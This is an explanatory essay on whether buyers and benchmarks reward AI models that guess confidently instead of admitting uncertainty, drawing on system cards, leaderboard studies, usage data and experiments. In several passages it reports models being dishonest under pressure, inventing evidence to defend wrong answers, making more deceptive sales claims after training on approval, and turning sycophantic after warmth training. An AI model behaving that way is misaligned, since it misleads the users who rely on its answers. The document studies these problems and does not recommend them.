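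Vendors sometimes disclose such problems in their system cards. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. Buyers who compare only benchmark tables won't see these findings.

### Vendors that advertise fewer errors

Some vendors reduce hallucinations and publicise the improvement, which they would have little reason to do if buyers rewarded only high scores. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's 2025 article on hallucination also worked as an advertisement, since it showed a newer model giving far fewer wrong answers than an older one.

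OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes a similar comparison, according to the technology site Aigazine. OpenAI used prompts that imitated real ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access check the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

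Responses with a major error were about a third less common in the latest model than in GPT-5.1, but only about a fifth less common than in GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5. This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which each generation guesses more than the last. It's weaker evidence about buyers, because both vendors published their results in system cards, which may be meant for researchers and regulators as much as customers.

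Legal research is a better test of what vendors think buyers want. A lawyer who cites an invented case may face court sanctions, so a research tool's errors are serious and hard to overlook. Companies selling these tools made reliability their main claim. In 2023, Casetext promoted its methods as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said its methods avoided them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

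The methods included retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a library of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This reduces the model's reliance on memory, but the search can return the wrong case or one that a later court overruled, and the model can misread the right passage. LexisNexis's guarantee was also narrower than it may have sounded, because a citation can lead to a real case even when the sentence before it misstates what the court decided.

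In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) report what they describe as the first preregistered evaluation of AI legal research tools. Preregistration means that researchers publish their plan before collecting results, so they can't later drop questions because they dislike the answers. They compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with the general-purpose model GPT-4. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

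These figures are shares of all responses, so they are closer to an error rate than to Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate. A lawyer who asks six unrelated questions has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one hallucination at a 17% rate, and about a nine-in-ten chance at 33%. The products may have changed in the more than two years since the study, so these rates may no longer apply. But they show that claims of eliminating hallucinations were false when independent researchers checked.

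This market offers evidence both for and against the hypothesis. Vendors clearly believed that lawyers would pay for a tool that doesn't make things up, and such demand selects against overconfidence. But Magesh and Surani point out that the vendors' claims were hard to assess because the products were closed systems. When buyers can't measure errors, a vendor can win sales by promising more reliability than it delivers, and that promise is itself overconfident. Legal action over false accuracy claims may deter some of this, but only once somebody has measured the errors.

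### The best of several noisy scores

A buyer who picks the model with the highest published score will on average expect too much from it, even when vendors report every score honestly. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the lot's value tends to win.

Suppose ten models would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a test of 500 questions. A model's score will rarely be exactly 80%, because the test may include more or fewer of the questions it can answer. The usual size of the deviation, the standard error, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the ten deviations are independent, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner therefore scores about 82.7% on average, 2.7 points above its true accuracy.

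How far the winning score overstates the model's accuracy depends on the length of the test and the number of models compared. The table gives the average overstatement, in percentage points, when every model's true accuracy is 80%.

| Questions | Standard error | Best of 2 models | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
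| 4,326 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The first row has 30 questions, the same number as the two AIME papers set each year, and the last row has as many as SimpleQA. AIME was the benchmark that developers highlighted most often in 2025, and having so few questions makes it one of the noisiest. Developers can remove the luck of a particular run by testing a model on AIME many times and averaging the results, but the score still depends on which 30 questions the examiners happened to set.

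Choosing the winner does the buyer no harm in this example, because all ten models are equally good, but planning around its score does. A company that puts 10,000 questions to the model will expect 1,730 wrong answers and get 2,000, about 16% more. It may have used the lower figure to decide how many staff should check the output, or whether anyone needs to. This buyer is overconfident by the definition used for models, even though no vendor has exaggerated.

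The overstatement shrinks when one model is clearly ahead. If one model's true accuracy is 90% and the other nine are at 80%, the best model will win practically every time, and its score will be right on average. The overstatement is worst when the candidates are close, which is also when a buyer is most likely to choose based on a difference of a point or two.

### Why shared questions help, and why they help less with guessing

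The calculation assumes that the errors in the models' scores are independent, but competing models are usually tested on the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores are too high, and this shared error doesn't affect which model comes first. Only errors that differ between models can make one win by luck.

If the correlation between the models' errors is ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 2.7 points become 1.9, and with a correlation of 0.8 they become 1.2. If the models all passed and failed the same questions, the winner's curse would disappear. The shared error would remain, but it would be as likely to make the buyer's expectation too low as too high.

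Picking the top scorer overstates the ability of models that guess. Suppose several models know the answers to the same 300 of 500 questions. Some abstain on the other 200, so each scores exactly 60%. The rest guess, with a 25% chance of being right each time, and average 70%. The guessers' scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the best of ten will score about 72%. Guessing thus adds ten points on average, and picking the best of ten guessers adds almost two more, while picking the best of ten models that abstain adds nothing.

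This assumes that the guesses are independent. Related models often make the same wrong guess, which would reduce the extra two points. But to the extent that guesses vary, choosing the top score favours guessers a little more than their average accuracy would suggest. The winner's accuracy in use is also more likely to fall below its score.

Differences in how testers run a benchmark add errors that remain even when models answer the same questions. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA was six points lower in Kalai and colleagues' run than in OpenAI's. If different settings caused that gap, testing with more questions wouldn't have closed it. Readers often can't check the settings. When Reuel and colleagues compared developers' own reports with outsiders' reports of the same tests, the developers had reported none of the basic details needed to reproduce a result, and the outsiders had reported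 only 16.6% of them.

### Choosing which scores to publish

A vendor can also create the winner's curse deliberately, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Developers could submit several variants privately and make only the top performer public. The paper shows that the best variant's expected score is strictly higher than that of a single submission.

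Its simulations generate artificial contests between models and turn the wins and losses into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that uses the gap between two ratings to predict how often one side beats the other. In one simulation, a developer whose model family has a lower average rating than a rival's overtakes the rival's only submission by entering several variants and keeping the best.

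In a hypothetical case, one developer's models all have a true rating of 1400 and a competitor's single model has a true rating of 1410, with a standard error of 10 points on each measured rating. If the first developer tests ten variants, the highest measured rating will average about 1415, five points above the better model's expected rating. The competitor could also test several variants, but only if it knew it had that option, and in the paper's simulation it does not do so.

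There are two good replies to this criticism. First, testing ten versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and because variants usually differ in quality as well as luck, part of the gain is real and the customer receives it. Second, the overstatement lasts only while the votes that decided the selection still count towards the published rating. If the leaderboard ignores those private votes and rates the published version on new ones, the rating should settle at the model's true level. The simulations show that a weaker family can get ahead through selection, but they don't show how often this has happened.

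Vendors can make a similar selection among benchmarks. A company might run a new model on twenty tests and highlight the six on which it has the biggest lead. Testing every model on the same questions doesn't protect the buyer from this, because the vendor is choosing the tests on which its own model did unusually well and its rivals didn't. This practice would lead to a large share of benchmarks being highlighted by only one developer, as Baack and colleagues found. But so would specialisation, with one developer building models for robotics and another for translation, so their count doesn't show whether vendors select benchmarks this way.

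A more telling sign would be a benchmark that a vendor highlighted for its last model and dropped for the next. Sometimes the reason is innocent, such as when the last model scored 99.9% and left almost no room for improvement. But if the last model scored 60%, the buyer should ask for the new model's score.

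## How buyers choose between models

Published accuracy scores can make guessing by models more common only if buyers act on those scores. Interviews, usage records and one experiment suggest that scores matter a great deal at some stages of a purchase and hardly at all at others.

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better score was conclusive.

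Benchmark scores often mattered to researchers. The leader of one AI team said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People working on products and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, which they couldn't learn from a ranking. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health.

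### A low score rules a model out

Hardy and colleagues found that a low score was more likely to disqualify a model than a high score was to get it approved. One research engineer described a very low score as a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

Using accuracy as a first filter could exclude careful models. In the four-model experiment on SimpleQA, a buyer who required at least 40% accuracy would have dropped Claude Opus 4.5 (37%) and kept GPT-5 and Grok 4 (49% each), although Claude gave far fewer wrong answers. When told to guess, Claude scored 46% and would have passed. Any later tests, however thorough, would cover only the remaining models. With a minimum of 30%, all of these models would have passed and the filter would have done no harm.

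Nineteen interviews can't show how many buyers filter this way. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, referrals and social media, and many were deciding whether to release their own model, not which one to buy. The study is therefore better evidence of how technical staff interpret scores than of how purchasing departments choose what to buy.

### Testing on the buyer's own work

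Many of the product and policy workers built their own benchmarks or checked outputs by hand. A chief technology officer said no benchmark covered the kinds of data his customers cared about. A PhD student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice results were a poor guide to how models did in the clinic. Participants in all three groups wanted people to try the models as well, but many said enough human evaluation was too expensive.

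Hospitals have good reason to run such tests. Hardy and colleagues cite an earlier study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which matched the accuracy it had shown against experts' labels. A hospital that relied on those figures would have overestimated all five.

Local testing makes the vendor's score less important, but it may still reward guessing. If a hospital tests a chatbot on 200 of its own questions and counts only the right answers, the questions are better, but the hospital is still scoring by accuracy. This problem doesn't affect a tool that sorts every scan into "suspicious" or "clear", because the tool never abstains. Confident answers may also appeal to staff during a pilot.

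Public buyers have a particular reason to want a standard score. Benchmarks began as a way to choose between computers. According to the history that Hardy and colleagues draw on, government buyers relied on standardised tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private buyers could use cheaper, less rigorous methods. The same duty could make accuracy scores attractive in a tender for AI, since an official can defend a published number to a losing bidder more easily than a colleague's impression. But a city that gets an AI feature in an update to software it already licenses may never compare models.

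### Why surveys of buyers need caution

Surveys could in principle show how buyers rank accuracy against price, security and existing contracts. The surveys of model demand cited in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) come from Kong, a software company, and from Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo Ventures, two venture capital firms. Venture capital firms invest in AI companies, so they may gain if a survey makes a product or the whole market look strong.

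Even in a survey with a neutral sponsor, a manager who ticks "accuracy" as the most important criterion may mean a high benchmark score, few mistakes in daily use or good results in the company's own trial. Guessing would improve a model's benchmark score but lead to more mistakes in daily use. It would be more useful to ask managers which models their company rejected, at what stage and on what evidence.

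### What usage data show

Economists can avoid these problems by looking at what buyers do. Most of their data come from OpenRouter, where a customer can switch models by changing one line of text. The site publishes how much text each model processes, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, combine these figures with benchmark results from Artificial Analysis. They reduce each model's results on up to 40 test items to a single capability score, then compare models from the same developer, allowing for price, speed and the amount of text a model can take in. A model one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its usage share. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 7 to 32 times, but the effect is large even at the lower end.

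The effect varies greatly with the type of work. The multiples below are calculated from the study's estimates for April 2024 to May 2025, and the traffic shares come from later data.

| Use | Share of classified traffic | Usage multiple for one standard deviation of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 21 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 9 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 8 |
| Health | 0.8% | 5 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 4.5 |
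| Trivia | 0.1% | 1.7 |

The trivia figure is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. When Zhang and colleagues include data up to October 2026, all the multiples shrink, to about 7 for programming and 1.5 or less for health and law. This is partly because the later data include only the 50 largest models in each category. But the effect across the platform also weakened after May 2025, possibly because most traffic now goes to a few leading models of similar ability.

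This pattern counts against the idea that buyers favour guessing. Guessing raises scores most on short factual questions, but in trivia, the category closest to those questions, scores barely affect demand. Programmers follow scores closely, but guessing adds little to scores on coding tests. Health and law deserve the most attention, because mistakes there are serious and demand did respond to scores, at least in the earlier period.

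Guessing on factual tests could still help sell a model to programmers if it raises a general index that they consult. When Zhang and colleagues measured capability only from tests of knowledge, the scores predicted usage nearly as well as scores from the full set of tests. If buyers respond only to the measured score, guessing would have to raise a model's capability score by about 0.15 standard deviations to produce the three-to-two sales advantage in the earlier invented example. Nobody has measured how much guessing raises the score.

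### Scores or the quality behind them?

The larger difficulty is that models with good scores also tend to be good products. A programmer may pick a high-scoring model because it fixed more bugs last week, without having seen a benchmark. The study's estimate would be much the same whether buyers respond to the quality they experience or to the published score, but a few points gained by guessing would attract them only if they respond to the score.

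Revisions to Artificial Analysis's main index could help test whether buyers use its ranking to choose models. Artificial Analysis changed the index's scale or contents at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. Some of these changes may have moved one model up relative to another while both models and their prices stayed the same. If usage then shifted towards the model that had moved up, buyers were probably using the ranking. Zhang and colleagues' results can't be used for this test because, to keep the scale consistent, they gave each model one fixed capability score across all the revisions.

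Buyers also don't always follow the scores. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined OpenRouter usage from January to April 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more heavily used than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 versus $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% versus 72.9%). Claude's customers may have noticed strengths that the benchmark missed, trusted the brand or used coding tools that worked better with it. But Gemini had only just been released, and Google at first limited how much each developer could use it, so the comparison is weaker evidence that buyers disregard scores than it first appears.

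Demirer and colleagues found a similar mismatch between scores and spending across the whole market. Models with nearly the same score could differ in price a hundredfold. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models with comparable scores, yet closed models still handled most traffic throughout 2025. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, but 90% of tokens went through models scoring about 0.6 or less, so for much of their work buyers seem to want a model that is good enough rather than the best available.

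Price doesn't explain everything either, though estimates of its effect differ widely. In *State of AI* (2026), an industry report on OpenRouter traffic, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. That figure comes from a trend line across models of very different quality, and because better models tend to cost more, it understates the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues adjust for capability and find about 7% more usage for the same price difference. Demirer and colleagues compare companies offering the same model and find slightly more than 10%. The last comparison is the most convincing, but it shows how buyers choose a host for a model, which is easier than choosing the model.

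### New customers matter more than switching

The usage studies seem to disagree about whether a better model takes customers from its rivals. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of an economists' workshop, reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another developer's models. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that rivals' newer models take about four-fifths of what it loses over the first year.

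In a market growing this fast, a model can keep most of its revenue and still lose market share. Among leading models still on sale after a year, the typical model earned only 8% less than it had soon after launch, while total revenue on the platform had grown about twelvefold. Most of the new spending had gone to other models. As with Lewontin's bacteria, models that guess could become more common even if no customer ever left a careful one.

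However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to follow scores. Most are application developers, and large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. The platform was also small, with revenue that Fradkin puts at just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $75 million a year. Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses were spending billions on access to models. If that is even roughly right, OpenRouter handled one or two per cent of the market. Its figures probably give an upper limit on how strongly scores affect the average business buyer.

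### When the supplier has already chosen

Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose customers probably include more established companies. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and one has a post at Amazon, which also sells access to models. Until mid-2025, when the records end, OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure. A company that bought all its AI through Azure could choose a larger or smaller OpenAI model, but it couldn't choose Claude, whatever its scores were, because Azure didn't add Anthropic's models until later.

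The supplier's choice of model may be the one that matters for such customers. If a software company uses accuracy scores to choose the model behind its customer-service product, thousands of its customers will use a model selected for accuracy without having looked at a score. Scores won't affect which model they use if the company chooses on price or because of a partnership.

In any given month, more than half of firms used only one model. The share using several had risen from about 25% to 50% in two years, but most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining use as experimentation. A small advantage when a firm chooses its main model can therefore bring that model nearly all of the firm's work.

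### An experiment on hidden quality

An experiment can show what buyers would have done with different information, which usage data can't. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested an idea from economics called the market for lemons. A lemon is a bad used car that looks like a good one. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. A vendor of a careful AI model could face the same problem if customers can't see the model's low error rate.

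The experiment had 330 participants, recruited online. Each made 30 decisions, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for every right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The researchers told participants that this number stayed the same, but not what it was.

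Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label of about 65% or 90%. All good systems had the high label, but so did one in three lemons. These lemons resembled models that do well on a benchmark but badly in use. A third group, tested only when nine of the systems were lemons, also saw a rating of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the one good system.

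The first two results columns in the table follow from these settings. The last column gives the measured benefit of accuracy labels over names alone.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Right answers when choosing at random | Right answers when choosing a high label | Extra right answers per ten decisions, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

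Accuracy labels led participants to pick far fewer lemons, but didn't change how often they used an AI system. The labels worked badly when there were nine lemons, because three of the four systems with a high accuracy label were lemons. Many participants kept using the AI systems even though they would have done better to ignore them, since people usually get 50% to 60% of such decisions right on their own.

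Participants who saw both the accuracy label and the data rating answered about three more questions in ten correctly than those who saw only names. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions to AI, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI.

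The experiment supports part of the case against headline scores. When accuracy was the only quality information available, people used it, and some picked systems whose hidden faults made them nearly useless. But the experiment also counts against simply removing the scores, because participants did worse without them when there were fewer lemons. None of the systems could answer "I don't know", so the experiment doesn't show whether buyers would prefer a model that guesses to one that admits uncertainty, or whether publishing error rates would change their choice.

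The study may also understate what companies learn from trials. The researchers replaced the ten systems after every decision, so participants could never get to know one the way a company can during a three-month pilot. Because the study fixed prices and simulated the sellers, it couldn't test whether good vendors would leave the market.

### Four routes to a purchase

Buyers can combine several routes in a single purchase, for example by using a leaderboard to make a shortlist and a pilot to make the final choice. The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, and the rating for tenders is based on the least.

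| Route | What usually decides | How much it depends on published accuracy | Where guessing could help a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard pick | A high public ranking, with easy switching afterwards | High | Wherever guesses raise the ranking score |
| Formal tender | Points awarded under written criteria | Medium or high, depending on the weight given to accuracy | At a minimum score, or in the points themselves |
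| Pilot | Results on the buyer's own work | Medium for the shortlist, low afterwards | Near the shortlist cut-off, and in the pilot if it counts only right answers |
| Default through an existing supplier | An existing cloud or software contract | Low for the customer | In the supplier's own choice of model |

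## Why confident answers do well in demonstrations and user votes

A buyer who watches a demonstration or runs a pilot judges a model by its answers instead of its scores. This gives overconfident models a second way to win sales, because confident wording that doesn't affect an accuracy score may still sway someone who can't check the answer. Psychologists studied the same problem with human advisers long before chatbots existed.

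### A market for advice

Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice, reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. Ariely (2009) describes the set-up in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*. Volunteers guessed the weight of people in photographs and earned money for right answers. Before each guess, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Each adviser split 100% probability across ten-pound weight ranges. A cautious adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighbouring range, while a confident one put everything on a single range. Before choosing an adviser, buyers saw the percentages but not which weight ranges they applied to.

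People tended to pick the more confident advisers. According to Ariely, they did so even when they knew an adviser hadn't been particularly accurate. Over later rounds the advice became more precise, but not more accurate.

In a second study, Radzevick and Moore paired each adviser with a customer, which removed the competition. Advisers were still overconfident, and this still helped them sell, but they were less overconfident than when they competed. In a third study, competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others. If the same holds for AI, inviting more vendors to demonstrate their products could make the problem worse.

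Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a "confidence arms race" among politicians. Each candidate tries to sound surer than the others, and once they all express maximum confidence, voters can't use confidence to judge competence.

Favouring confidence can be reasonable, because people who know more are often surer of themselves. But Moore and Bazerman also describe an experiment in which observers favoured confidence that had nothing to do with knowledge. Researchers told some people that they had done well on a maths test and others that they had done badly, regardless of their results. The two groups then did about equally well on a second test. Observers knew that the researchers had assigned high or low confidence at random, but still bet money on the confident group. Buyers might likewise favour a confident model even if they know that its vendor can change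 its tone with a line of instructions.

### When advisers' errors come to light

Overconfident advisers lose credibility when people can see their mistakes. In the first of two experiments in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people estimated weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser. The adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and its advice on the first five photographs was either all correct or all wrong. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs, and later rated the adviser's credibility out of 5.

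| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied the feedback. People who received no feedback couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones. On average, they moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure adviser's.

A third group could get feedback by giving up a lottery ticket that might have won them $100. At least once, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought feedback, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unsure ones among people who never bought feedback, but no more persuasive among those who did. Buyers may have been more careful people to begin with, so this contrast between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence. But Sah and colleagues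 assigned the advisers at random, so the advisers' confidence caused the difference in how many people bought feedback.

Advisers can sometimes express doubt without losing credibility. In experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, described in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people rated confident advisers above unconfident ones but didn't mark advice down for giving a probability, such as a 57% chance that a team would win, or a range of likely scores. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. A vendor might therefore lose fewer sales if its model's answer is "about 60% likely" rather than "I'm not sure", especially if the buyers think carefully.

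### Chatbots that are always wrong

Feedback matters just as much when the adviser is a language model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

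When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they accepted the accurate model's advice 38% of the time and the wrong model's 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

Even feedback gave limited protection. In the first experiment, with 123 students, some participants saw the model give four wrong answers in a row, but it still persuaded 61% of them to change their answer to a fifth question. The researchers chose a fifth question that each participant was unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

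Participants relied heavily on the model at first and became warier only after seeing it make mistakes. This is a problem for buyers, who see a demonstration before most evidence of the model's errors is available. However, the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, which a vendor is unlikely to do. The questions were also so hard that students in the first experiment got only 49% right on their own, about the same as guessing. A specialist testing a model in their own field should catch more mistakes.

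### Hedged answers

Jones and colleagues varied the model's accuracy but not its tone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 304 people, varied how confident the AI sounded. A moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's position. Definitive statements could discourage them from changing sides, while low confidence could push them away from the AI's suggestion because it seemed unreliable. On this evidence, a vendor would gain by removing most hedges, but not by making the model sound certain of every answer.

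Hedged advice can help people make good decisions but make the product seem less impressive. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people received AI advice about moves on a game board. With hedged advice, their decisions were about as good as in a condition where the board was visible, but they judged the hedged advice 24.9 points less confident. A buyer who relied on impressions could reject a product that worked equally well.

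The hedges also need to be in the right places. When the model in that study wrote its own hedges, it seemed about as unsure as before, but people accepted wrong moves 13.8 percentage points more often. A model that adds "I may be mistaken" to every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check.

Other ways of displaying doubt have had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors. In the same study, marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores made users' trust more realistic but didn't improve their decisions, because users couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same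 score. A confidence display may reassure a buyer in a demonstration without helping staff catch mistakes.

### Agreeable answers

People also rate agreeable models more highly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the default had no extra instructions. They tested all four on standard questions and on questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it out of 5.

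| Version | Accuracy on standard questions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect rating compared with objective version | Satisfaction rating compared with objective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The versions were almost equally accurate on the standard questions, but a buyer choosing by user ratings would reject the one that performed best under pressure. People also trusted the objective version less than the default. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably.

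The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because participants rated the versions after discussing matters of opinion. The instructions changed both the model's tone and its readiness to agree, so Naveed and Fain can't say which change people disliked. The agreeable versions did no better than the default, so vendors may gain little by making their models more flattering.

### What wins a vote

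Users' votes on Chatbot Arena may reflect similar reactions. Developers also collect people's choices between answers and use them to build reward models, programs that predict which answer people will prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the wording of answers that human raters had chosen or rejected. Raters penalised hedges, but they did not favour expressions of strong certainty, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. A reward model's scores followed a similar pattern, averaging 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and less for hedged ones. Like the experiment on tone, these results suggest that plain, unqualified statements do best, even though they are overconfident whenever the model's information gave good reason for doubt.

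Reward models respond differently when confidence is expressed as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently rated the high-confidence versions higher, even for answers that had lost the original comparison.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models used as judges favoured vague and flattering answers more strongly than human raters did. Buyers who have a language model judge the answers in a pilot to avoid human bias may therefore make these biases worse.

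In 2024, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard introduced a version of its ranking that adjusts for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. This helps when a model wins votes by writing more, but it doesn't help voters identify the right answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a reward model for one bias can shift training pressure to others. It cites evidence that human raters favour longer answers and answers that match the user's beliefs. If leaderboards work the same way, a correction for length could give vendors more reason to make their models agree with users.

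The same paper cites an experiment in which training models on human approval raised their approval but barely changed how often they were correct. The models learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or selectively chosen.

### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models directly on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another language model played 20 readers with different biographies, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each writing model on the messages most readers preferred. One of the two training methods also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

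In the paper's best-known result, sales rose by about 6% while deceptive marketing rose by 14%. The second increase is small in absolute terms, because the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. These rates are averages of three runs of an automated check, and in two of those runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. So few extra falsehoods can't account for most of the gain in sales, which probably came from better writing.

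The evidence from social media is stronger but inconsistent. Qwen's rate of false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, with a large increase in all three runs of the check, but Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and other demographic details, misrepresentation in sales pitches again rose on average, but false information in campaign statements didn't.

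Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the originals in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But this doesn't show that they were responding to the false claims, and El and Zou note that real customers may know enough to penalise fabrications. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful even when it is instructed to stay truthful, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens or how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

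An Oxford study in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), found a larger effect from training for warmth. After researchers trained five models to give warmer responses, the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, but their scores on standard tests didn't fall. The warm models gave more incorrect medical advice and were more likely to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness.

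A response can be warm and still full of doubt, so the study's findings about warmth don't show that training a model to sound sure would increase its errors. The study still matters to buyers because warmth is easy to notice in a demonstration, while the errors that came with it didn't show up in standard tests.

### Where buyers can discover errors before signing

A short demonstration is unlikely to reveal much, even if the vendor doesn't choose the questions. A model that gets 5% of a buyer's questions wrong has a 36% chance of answering 20 of them without a mistake. With 100 questions, the chance falls below 1%, but this helps only if reviewers recognise the mistakes. If they notice just one error in five, they have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong in 100 answers, about the same as if they had checked 20 answers perfectly.

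Public votes have the same weakness. Some voters know the right answer, but the others have to judge by how convincing each response seems. More votes reduce random error, but they don't correct a mistake that most voters miss.

A pilot can be a better test when the work soon exposes mistakes. A programmer can see within minutes whether a model's fix passes its tests, and an accounts department can compare the totals that a model extracts from invoices with its own ledger. In these settings, overconfidence should make users trust a model less, as it did with the advisers whose errors participants could see.

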